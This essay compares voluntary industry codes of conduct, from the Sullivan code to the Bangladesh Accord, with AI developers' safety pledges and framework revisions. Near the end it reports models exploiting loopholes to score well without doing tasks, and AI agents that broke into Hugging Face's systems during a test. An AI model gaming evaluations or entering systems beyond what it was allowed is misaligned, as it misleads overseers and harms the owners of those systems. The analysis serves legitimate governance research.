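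The workplace improvements are harder to attribute to the code. A fair test would compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, before and after 1977. Murray mentions some evidence that American subsidiaries did better than South African firms on desegregation and promotion. But Webb cites a survey of 282 firms that found foreign-owned companies were already more favourable to unions than local ones in 1975, two years before the code. South African labour law was also changing after 1979, and industry was short of skilled workers of any race.

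The departures had several overlapping causes. More than 100 American companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the 18 months before Sullivan told them to leave, so his call cannot have caused those sales, though his deadline may have contributed. During the same months the uprising spread, the economy worsened, cities tightened their purchasing rules and Congress passed the 1986 act. The act did not order existing businesses to leave, and no available figures separate its effect from that of the purchasing rules. The cause is clearer for Mobil, which stayed after 1987 but sold its business in 1989, blaming a change in American tax law that had made operating in South Africa more expensive.

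The code probably played a small part in ending apartheid. At their peak, the signatories' subsidiaries employed 62,400 people, a tiny share of the country's workforce. The strongest claim that the code had a wider effect is that it encouraged the Wiehahn reforms, after which Black union membership grew ninefold between 1980 and 1986. But some of the evidence for that claim comes from the signatories' own committee, and the government was also responding to strikes and a shortage of skilled labour. Sullivan later described his work as "only one of a number of significant efforts" (quoted from *Economic Imperatives and Ethical Values in Global Business*).

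## What codes achieved in other industries

American companies in South Africa risked losing investors if their grades were poor, so they spent money on whatever raised the grades. Economists often analyse such choices with a condition that goes back to Gary Becker's article *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A firm that cares only about profit will keep a costly commitment when the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction exceeds what it would gain by breaking it.

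Suppose breaking a commitment would save a company $50 million, and there is a 20% chance that anyone finds out. The company's expected loss is a fifth of the sanction, so the sanction has to exceed $250 million to deter it. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 50%, a sanction above $100 million is enough.

Detection rarely leads directly to a sanction, because someone also has to complain and someone has to rule against the company. If each of these steps happens only half the time, the chance of a sanction falls from 20% to 5%, and the sanction has to exceed $1 billion to deter the breach. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond some point only better detection helps. This matters most for breaches that outsiders rarely see, such as poor security at an AI developer.

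The condition leaves out several factors that make breaches less likely. A company may fear for its reputation, which works like a sanction but is hard to quantify. Its engineers may refuse to take part in a breach, resign over it or tell a journalist. Some managers keep a promise simply because they made it. The condition also leaves out factors that make breaches more likely. A manager who expects to change jobs within two years may ignore a sanction that will take five, and a company may not know how to comply, which the threat of a sanction won't fix.

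People who design codes disagree about how much these omissions matter. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, describe two views. One is that firms will shirk unless someone monitors and punishes them. The other is that firms often fall short because they lack knowledge or have not absorbed the norm, so they need discussion, advice and contact with better firms.

### Comparing firms that signed with firms that did not

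Firms choose whether to sign a code, so those that sign may already differ from those that don't. This selection bias is the main difficulty in judging what any voluntary code achieved. A code can look effective because firms that already met its standards joined, or useless or even harmful because firms with bad records joined to deflect criticism.

Comparing how much signatories and non-signatories changed is a better test of a code than comparing their current emissions. Suppose the average signatory emitted 120 tonnes of a pollutant a year before signing and emits 100 now, while the average non-signatory went from 65 tonnes to 60 over the same period. Signatories still emit more, but they have cut 20 tonnes and the others only 5. Economists call this comparison of changes "difference-in-differences". It removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but it still misleads if the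 signatories would have improved faster anyway, perhaps because dirtier plants have cheaper cuts left to make.

Researchers also commonly match each signatory with non-signatories of similar size and industry, though they can match only on characteristics they have measured. Another common remedy is to use an "instrument", something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other effect on its conduct, though good instruments are rare.

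The method used to study a voluntary programme can change the conclusion about whether it worked. In the 33/50 programme of the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, first by a third and then by half. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participants cut their releases more than other companies did, but later work by Vidovic and Khanna found little evidence that the programme was the reason. Comparing participants with non-participants can also miss a real effect if companies join to avoid regulation, because the same threat may lead non-participants to clean up too.

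### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact involves the least outside control of the codes compared here. Nobody verifies its members' annual reports, and until the rules changed in 2009, a company could go four years without filing one before the Compact removed it. John Ruggie, who helped design the Compact, described its core as a learning forum in which companies would present case studies and good practices would drive out bad ones. Georg Kell, who ran it, said in 2010 that it did not make judgments about companies.

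Berliner and Prakash tested whether learning was enough. They followed 2,950 publicly traded American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 had joined by the end of 2009. They used ratings from the research firm KLD, whose analysts recorded each company's "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions or a recent controversy over labour in the supply chain. A company can acquire most of the strengths cheaply, but removing a concern usually requires changing its main business. Earlier research had found that KLD's environmental concerns correlated with actual pollution, while its environmental strengths did not.

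Companies that joined gained about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns than non-members. They therefore took more low-cost measures while their performance on expensive ones worsened. Members had more concerns than other companies even before joining, which suggests that some joined to repair their reputations.

The result held when Berliner and Prakash matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profits, and again when they also matched by sector. They also used instrumental variables, namely the number of other companies in the same sector that had joined, at home and in seven other countries, on the theory that companies copy their peers. This made the estimated effects larger. Strengths did not clearly rise in one of their models, and concerns did not fall in any of them.

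It is less certain that joining made companies worse. The sample included only 42 members, all of them American and publicly traded. The instruments fail if a scandal hits a whole sector, since it might both push companies to join and lower their ratings. Membership could also attract critics, whose complaints then become "controversies". Berliner and Prakash checked for this and found no sign that analysts examined members' concerns more closely than non-members'. The safer conclusion is that in its first decade the Compact did not lead large American companies to make costly improvements.

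The Global Compact may have had a smaller benefit. Thrall (2021) found that its members were significantly more likely to respond openly when campaigners accused them of human rights abuses. An open response gives campaigners something to check, though it is much easier for a company than ending the abuse.

### Responsible Care before outside audits

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless firms also hurt careful ones. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

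The code contained more than 100 management practices, on matters from emergency planning to waste, but it set no emission levels. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment. The association could expel members, but at the time of the paper it had never expelled one for failing to meet the code. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules, as well as timidity, help explain this restraint, because they often restrict the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

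King and Lenox compared members with non-members at 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They took emissions from a public register, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. They also measured how well known firms were by asking business students which company names they recognised. Well-known firms joined more often, as did larger firms and firms that polluted more than others in their sector.

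Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the pace of improvement rose only among non-members, perhaps because critics concentrated on companies outside the programme. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

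Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explained that the King and Lenox result was hard to interpret because the analysis that allowed for fixed differences between plants relied on the few plants whose membership changed and on unreliable output figures. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

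The study's method relied on the fact that a company joins as a whole, while pollution differs from plant to plant. For example, if local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the programme becomes cheaper for Dow to join, but this does not directly make a plant in Louisiana any cleaner. The New Jersey pressure can therefore serve as an instrument for Dow's membership when estimating the programme's effect on pollution in Louisiana. This assumes that Dow does not transfer the cleaner technology to Louisiana. Dow might well do so, though the study includes statistical checks on the assumption.

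In the published version, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have had outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated effect equals about four years of that decline. An increase that large is surprising, because nothing the code required would raise emissions. Membership may have protected companies from outside pressure that would have made them cut pollution.

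The programme's record on accidents looks better. Over the same years, members' plants appear to have had fewer accidents than comparable plants, although estimates of the reduction range from 0.66 to about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. The deterrence condition may explain the difference, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, stops production and is impossible to hide. A company therefore gains less by neglecting safety than by neglecting emissions that mostly harm its neighbours.

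### What outside certification changed

The association announced in 2002 that it would require outside certification, and launched the scheme in 2005. Independent auditors visited each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. If members had shirked because nobody checked, the audits should have helped. In 2014, Berliner and Prakash cited an early analysis in which members began to pollute less than non-members once the audits started.

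The published version of that research reached a different conclusion. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities in the same period. These studies do not rule out a small effect, but they are the most direct tests of adding outside checks to an existing code, and neither supports the idea that an audit is enough.

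The most likely explanation is that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, not that it had reduced its emissions to a particular level. A company could therefore be certified while still polluting heavily. The audit clause in the White House Accord has a similar weakness.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that its members have reduced their hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo outside audits. Figures for members alone can't show whether the code contributed, because members might have made the same reduction without it.

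The American nuclear industry had a stronger arrangement. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected their plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a company to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. But the industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so none gained much by having lower safety standards than the others. Rees's evidence was a detailed study of this one industry, with no non-members for comparison.

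### The breast-milk substitutes code and national law

In the 1970s, campaigners accused infant formula makers of giving away samples in maternity wards in poor countries. When a mother stops breastfeeding, her milk supply soon falls and she has to keep buying formula. If she has only dirty water to mix it with, or dilutes it to make it last, her baby may fall ill or starve. In May 1981 the World Health Assembly adopted an international code by 118 votes to 1, with the United States against. Under the code, companies should not advertise formula to the public, give mothers free samples, or count formula sales towards their marketing staff's bonuses. The rule on bonuses would have removed one motive for staff to break the other rules.

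The assembly adopted the code as a recommendation, so a company has a legal duty to follow it only where a state has turned the text into law. *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024), a report by the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the campaign network IBFAN, found that 146 of 194 countries had put at least part of the code into law, but only 33 had laws substantially in line with it. Companies are also supposed to follow the code and monitor their own compliance even where no law requires it.

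Two surveys give some idea of what national law added. In *Violations of the international code of marketing of breast milk substitutes* (1998), Taylor reported on interviews with mothers in four cities. In Bangkok, 97 of 370 mothers had received free samples of formula, bottles or teats, compared with 1 of 385 in Dhaka. Bangladesh had passed a law on formula marketing in 1984, while Thailand still relied on voluntary rules. The law may explain only part of the difference, because families in Bangkok were richer and companies had more to gain from giving samples there.

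*Monitoring compliance with the International Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes in west Africa* (Aguayo and colleagues, 2003) compared Burkina Faso, which had a law on marketing breastmilk substitutes, with neighbouring Togo, which did not, and found similar levels of violation in both. It concluded that a law also needs training, information and effective monitoring. The survey was small and took place at one point in time, so it could not show whether violations in Burkina Faso had fallen since the law was passed. The finding still fits the deterrence condition, because a large fine has little effect on a company that doesn't expect its violations to be detected.

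A code can be useful in its own right even when its text becomes law. Legislators in dozens of countries had a draft to copy, and campaigners could use one list of forbidden practices everywhere. The list names specific acts, such as giving a mother a sample, so a nurse or volunteer can recognise a breach without seeing the company's records. This helps explain why monitors could document violations even in countries where nobody could punish them.

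### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had inspected factories in the building for foreign buyers but had not checked whether the building was structurally sound. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered some 1,600 factories.

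Engineers working for the Accord, not for the brands or factory owners, inspected every factory for fire, electrical and structural dangers. The Accord published each report online with a schedule of repairs. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. A factory owner who ignored a missing fire door was therefore almost certain to be caught and could lose most of his foreign customers, which would cost him far more than installing the door.

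The brands faced a sanction too. The committee that ran the Accord had equal numbers of union and company seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. If it could not settle a dispute, either side could go to binding arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award. Workers who have tried to sue over ordinary supplier codes have rarely had such a clear route to enforcement.

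In 2016 the union federations brought two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, accusing two brands of failing to get their suppliers to make repairs on time. Both brands settled. The second agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers' factories. Confidentiality rules kept the brands' names secret, so the cases did less for public accountability than an open trial would have.

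The inspectors found more than 80,000 safety problems in roughly the first 1,100 factories. By the time the first Accord expired in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the problems from the initial inspections. The 85% figure is much better evidence than a company's report on its own progress, because outside engineers checked the repairs and published the results for each factory. But it doesn't show how many lives the repairs saved, and it covers only the problems the engineers looked for. The inspections did not yet cover boilers in July 2017, when one exploded at a factory in the Accord and killed 13 people.

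It is also unclear how much the binding contract contributed. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies set up a separate Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, without unions as parties and with weaker legal duties. It too inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that failed to make repairs. By the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since each group ran its own inspections. Still, they suggest that inspections and the threat of losing buyers led to much of the repair work, and that arbitration may have mattered more for keeping brands from quietly dropping their commitments. All exporters were also under intense scrutiny after Rana Plaza, so some repairs would have happened without either group.

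One part of the Bangladeshi experience has unusually strong evidence because it was tested in a randomised experiment. Bangladesh requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many had ignored the rule. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) reports an experiment with 84 supplier factories, run with the Alliance and its 29 member companies, in which buyers pressed a randomly chosen group of factories to comply first. Those factories complied more fully with the law on committees, with small improvements in measures of safety and in workers' awareness of it. Because the group was chosen at random, selection could not explain the result. Most of the gains came from factories that were already well managed.

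### A comparison of 132 codes

The Accord's division of power resembles an earlier proposal by business ethicists. In 1999 Ans Kolk, Rob van Tulder and Carlijn Welters compared 132 codes from companies, business groups, campaign groups and international organisations. According to Carnegie Council's *The Promise of Corporate Codes of Conduct* (2000), their main conclusion was that companies' own codes showed the most potential, provided that outside groups helped to write, monitor and support them. Codes from international organisations were stricter in some respects, but bodies such as the UN could not punish companies that ignored them.

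Carnegie Council also argues that a company will build a code into everyday decisions if it regards the code as its own, but will do the minimum if the code is forced on it. The article cites research by Gary Weaver and Linda Treviño, who found that ethics programmes changed employees' attitudes when they were part of ordinary management and did little when they existed for show. A survey in 2000 found that merely having a code was not associated with less pressure on managers to compromise their ethics.

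This evidence has another form of the selection problem. Companies that care about ethics are more likely both to write a code and to build it into their work, so the code may get credit for the effects of values the company already held. Kolk and her co-authors judged likely compliance largely from what the codes provided, such as monitoring and penalties. They did not measure what the 132 sets of companies then did, so their comparison is better evidence about how codes differ than about which ones work.

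Outside pressure and ownership can also go together. The brands joined the Accord under great public pressure and then held half the votes in running it. In South Africa, by contrast, Black workers had no say in the grading. A company's initial willingness seems to matter less than whether the people the code is meant to protect can influence how it is applied.

### Which features went with results

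In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists what the more effective programmes share: campaigners or a threat of regulation to discipline members, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. The nuclear institute and the Bangladesh Accord fit this description well. Responsible Care after 2005 is a difficult case for it, because adding impartial auditors had no measurable effect on emissions.

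The type of check probably explains the difference. The Accord's engineers looked for a particular fire door and returned to see whether the owner had installed it, whereas the chemical auditors looked for a management system. Checks are more useful when inspectors examine the conduct or the danger itself and when the public can read the results for each site.

Who pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants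 cut their pollution. A regulator could act on these audits because they were done under a law, which is not guaranteed with a voluntary code.

The best-supported finding is that codes without monitoring or sanctions did not bring costly improvements at the companies studied. This held for two different codes under several methods of correcting for selection. The studies cover only American companies and no years after 2010.

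It is less clear which remedy works. Strong codes tend to follow disasters, when customers and governments are already pressing companies to change. Inspection, publication and sanctions usually arrive together with that pressure, so their effects are hard to separate. The experiments in Bangladesh and Gujarat separate some of them, and both suggest that active outside checking helps, but in each case a law already required what the firms were asked to do. No comparable experiment has tested a promise based only on a voluntary code.

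## Whether AI developers have kept their pledges

There are too few frontier AI developers for a study like the one that compared thousands of chemical plants inside and outside a code. Outsiders can still read what developers publish, compare successive versions of their policies, and examine the few occasions when keeping a promise meant giving something up.

### What companies disclosed about the White House pledges

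Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had asked outsiders to attack its models to find weaknesses. They answered these for all 16 signatories, using only documents the companies had published by the end of December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

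Of the eight commitments, companies had the lowest average score on protecting their model weights, whichever of the study's two figures is used. The average is 17% in the study's summary and 23% in its detailed results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is listed at 0% in the text and 100% in the table of scores. At least ten companies scored 0% on this commitment.

The scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep details of its security from potential attackers. Scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies received the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even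 though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse there.

Even a perfect measure of companies' conduct would not show that the pledges changed it. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges fitted the first group's existing business better. This is the selection problem again, since companies find it easiest to promise what they already do.

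Evidence on disclosure since 2024 is mixed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they reveal, found that transparency improved at first and then declined. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, lowered its grades for information sharing at Anthropic and OpenAI but raised Google DeepMind's. Neither measure uses the 30 questions behind the 53% average, so that average could now be higher or lower. Some disclosure is now mandatory because the European Union and California have rules on safety frameworks.

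### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because they required the 16 original signatories to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected and dated every framework that developers had published. Ten of the 16 signatories met the deadline or missed it by about a day. Four had published by June 2024, and four more did so between 3 and 9 February 2025. xAI published a draft on 10 February, and Cohere apparently followed a day later.

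Besides publishing a framework, each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and stay below them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, records which frameworks contain such provisions. The table combines its findings with the frameworks' publication dates.

| Original signatory | First framework | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
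|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | June 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Yes | Yes | No |
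| Cohere | February 2025 | No | No | No |
| IBM | None; a summary of its existing governance | – | – | – |
| Samsung | None for severe risks; a framework for AI on its devices | – | – | – |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None | – | – | – |

Only six of the 16 therefore had a framework with all three elements in December 2025. METR checked whether each element was present, not how good it was, so six is an upper limit. Google's February 2025 framework, for example, said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, a condition that is not in the Seoul text. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded nine days after the deadline that most signatories had not met every part of their promise.

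Four more companies joined the commitments later. Magic already had a framework, and NVIDIA published one a week after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other two, 01.AI and Minimax, as having none. In September 2026, Zhu counted twelve developers with a framework, the same twelve that METR lists. The six original signatories that missed the deadline had apparently still not published anything that qualified, and no penalty had followed.

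### Grades from outside reviewers

The most recent broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

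The leading companies' scores had hardly changed since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) the previous December. Anthropic's average went from 2.67 to 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. Scores changed more among lower-ranked companies, with xAI falling from 1.17 to 0.65 and Meta rising from 1.10 to 1.32.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long advocated strong action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so it is not a neutral judge. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may explain part of Mistral's grade, but a company that publishes its weights can also publish a safety framework.

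The grades also don't measure whether a company kept its pledges, since a safety framework can become more thorough while binding the company less. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- during the same months that it dropped its best-known promise, and the July report criticises the company for doing so.

Another approach is to test the models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 that covers 17 benchmarks. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing its task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. These results measure how the models behave, so a company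 can't improve them by writing a better policy. But the pledges set no maximum rate for any of these behaviors, so even a rate of 62.8% doesn't breach them.

### How developers revise their frameworks

Companies can also change what they promised. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions of safety frameworks from seven developers and traced 710 commitments through them. He called a change material if it altered, for instance, what a commitment covers, what triggers it, or how binding it is. He then asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn of the change.

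There are two ways to count undisclosed changes. Suppose Company B makes ten material changes to its framework. Its changelog describes four clearly, for example by stating that the company will now test its models twice a year instead of four times. It covers three more only with the line "we updated our security procedures", which doesn't show whether security became stricter or looser. It omits the other three. The strict count treats both the vague and the omitted changes as undisclosed, so the rate is 60%. The lenient count includes only the omitted ones, so the rate is 30%.

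Developers published some account of revisions containing 392 material changes. In those accounts, they identified 140 of the changes clearly, mentioned 134 only vaguely and omitted 118. The undisclosed share is 64% if vague mentions count as undisclosed and 30% if they don't. Neither rate includes xAI's 88 changes, because xAI never published an account of its revisions. Anyone could still find the undisclosed changes by comparing the old and new versions line by line.

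Some of the changes matter a good deal. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as AI progress speeding up substantially ("e.g. 2x") from its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the number and the dates in the next version, while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog. Meta replaced the text of its framework without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones.

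Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. If the 173 new commitments were included and all counted as strengthenings, these changes would make up slightly less than half of the total. That count would favor the developers too much, since a new promise to write a report may not make up for the loss of a promise to stop. But the 75% figure alone makes the revisions look more one-sided than they were.

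Zhu also found that companies disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings. On the strict count, companies did not disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies apparently omitted weakenings only slightly more often than strengthenings, but described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives.

The study has serious limits. Zhu, its only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases himself. Versions of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. After repeat runs disagreed with his codes, Zhu re-examined 249 entries. The lenient rate then fell from 53% to 30%, which suggests it is fragile, while the strict rate barely changed. Two further models also coded whether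 companies had announced changes, but their agreement with Zhu was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The study had only eight revisions with an account to examine and no comparison with other industries, so it can't show whether 64% is unusually high.

Developers can weaken a commitment without breaking it, because the frameworks allow revision. But for someone who relied on the old text, the effect may be much the same as a breach.

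### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

The most debated revision was Anthropic's. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling its models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to keep them safe. In October 2024, the second version replaced this with a promise to "act promptly" to reduce the risk until the required safeguards were ready. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

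Some firm commitments to stop development remained in force until 2026. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would pause training a model if the model proved as capable as one that required stronger security than the company had in place. As a last resort, it would delete a model's weights.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed both promises. Anthropic now commits to delaying a dangerous model only if it has a significant lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In that case, it requires a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and will delay development and release as needed. This commitment ends if Anthropic believes it has lost the lead. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry,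 and adds regular risk reports.

In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", while still describing the risks that the industry has to address together. It also said it preferred to change the policy openly before its models reached the higher levels of danger. A reasonable argument for this is that if one careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the dangerous models arrive anyway, perhaps only slightly later, and the careful developer has less money and influence when they do. A company that expects to break a promise also does better to withdraw it in advance than to break it under pressure.

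The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described such changes as a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Their objection is strong because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. People who joined or supported the company partly because of the promise could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic had taken competition into account.

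Anthropic was more open about the main change than about the details. Its announcement explained at length why it was giving up the pause. But the revision contained 86 material changes, and Zhu judged that Anthropic's account, at more than 14,000 words, clearly identified only 28 of them. The account didn't mention, for example, that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

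The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Meta's earlier framework ruled out releasing a model in its "high" risk category. The 2026 version allows release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and Meta states this change explicitly in the changelog.

### Costly promises under competition

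A developer loses little by promising to pause while the danger is years away. Keeping the promise becomes more expensive as the models improve, because the developer then has more customers to lose and, often, closer rivals. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a developer $5 billion in sales, while breaking its pledge would cost it $1 billion in lost staff and goodwill. Everyone would notice the breach, so better detection wouldn't help meet the deterrence condition. The sanction would have to grow or the pause would have to cost less, which mainly requires rivals to pause too.

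Developers have therefore turned to conditional promises. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The institute notes that these offers apply only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, all stop at once on terms that everyone can verify. No company has agreed to go first, and the offers don't define what would start or end a pause, so a developer can sincerely support a pause without ever having to make one.

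Anthropic's rule, which requires it to delay only when it is well ahead of other developers, has a similar weakness. Only one developer can be well ahead of all the others, so if every company adopted the rule, at most one would have to delay. When the top two or three are level, none would, and that is also when each is under the most pressure to take risks. The rule still has some value because it stops a clear leader from using its whole lead to go faster, but Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a lead.

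Developers have both kept and abandoned promises about military work. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. But it also reports that Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Anthropic kept this narrow ban even though a rival could take the work.

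One explanation is that the two promises serve different purposes. The pause was meant to make the world safer, so it loses much of its point if other developers continue. Refusing to take part in domestic surveillance can be what Nozick calls a side constraint, which a company has reason to respect whatever its rivals do. The refusal also lost the company only one customer, whereas a pause could threaten the whole business. This is only one case, but it suggests that a universal minimum will last longer if developers promise to refuse specific acts rather than to stop competing.

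A ban may be hard to apply even when a company is willing to lose money over it. After reports linked Anthropic's model to an American strike in Iran that killed around 120 children, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the model. He added that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic could refuse a contract, but once it had supplied the model, it depended on its customer to learn how the model was used.

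### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. It is hard to name a pledge that this clearly violated. The 2023 White House commitments required companies to test their models' ability to hack and use tools, so running such tests was part of keeping the pledge. But the commitments did not require companies to keep the models contained during those tests.

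Most safety frameworks had the same gap. METR describes the usual concern about hacking as AI helping malicious actors carry out attacks. In the Hugging Face case, a developer had lost control of its own agents, and no malicious customer was involved. METR listed loss of control, or something close to it, among the dangers in several developers' frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. For OpenAI, it listed biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but OpenAI added loss of control in a companion document in May 2026, two months before the break-in.

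The frameworks also focus on release, but a break-in during a test happens before any release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse during development only for models at the Critical level. The Future of Life Institute's July report, whose evidence predates the incident, had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before using them widely.

The harm was also too small for the promises to cover. A developer could let its agents break into one company after another without causing anything close to the mass deaths or enormous losses that OpenAI's framework covers. A ban on entering other people's systems without permission, like those in ordinary computer-crime laws, would have covered the incident much better than a threshold for catastrophe. The White House Accord, signed two months later, has no such ban.

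OpenAI's two-week training pause and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra are some evidence on the other side, because no pledge clearly required either step. Companies will evidently make some sacrifices when a danger is visible and they would be blamed for it. But it is still much easier for them to pause briefly after an accident than to begin an open-ended pause before one happens.

### Embedded evaluators

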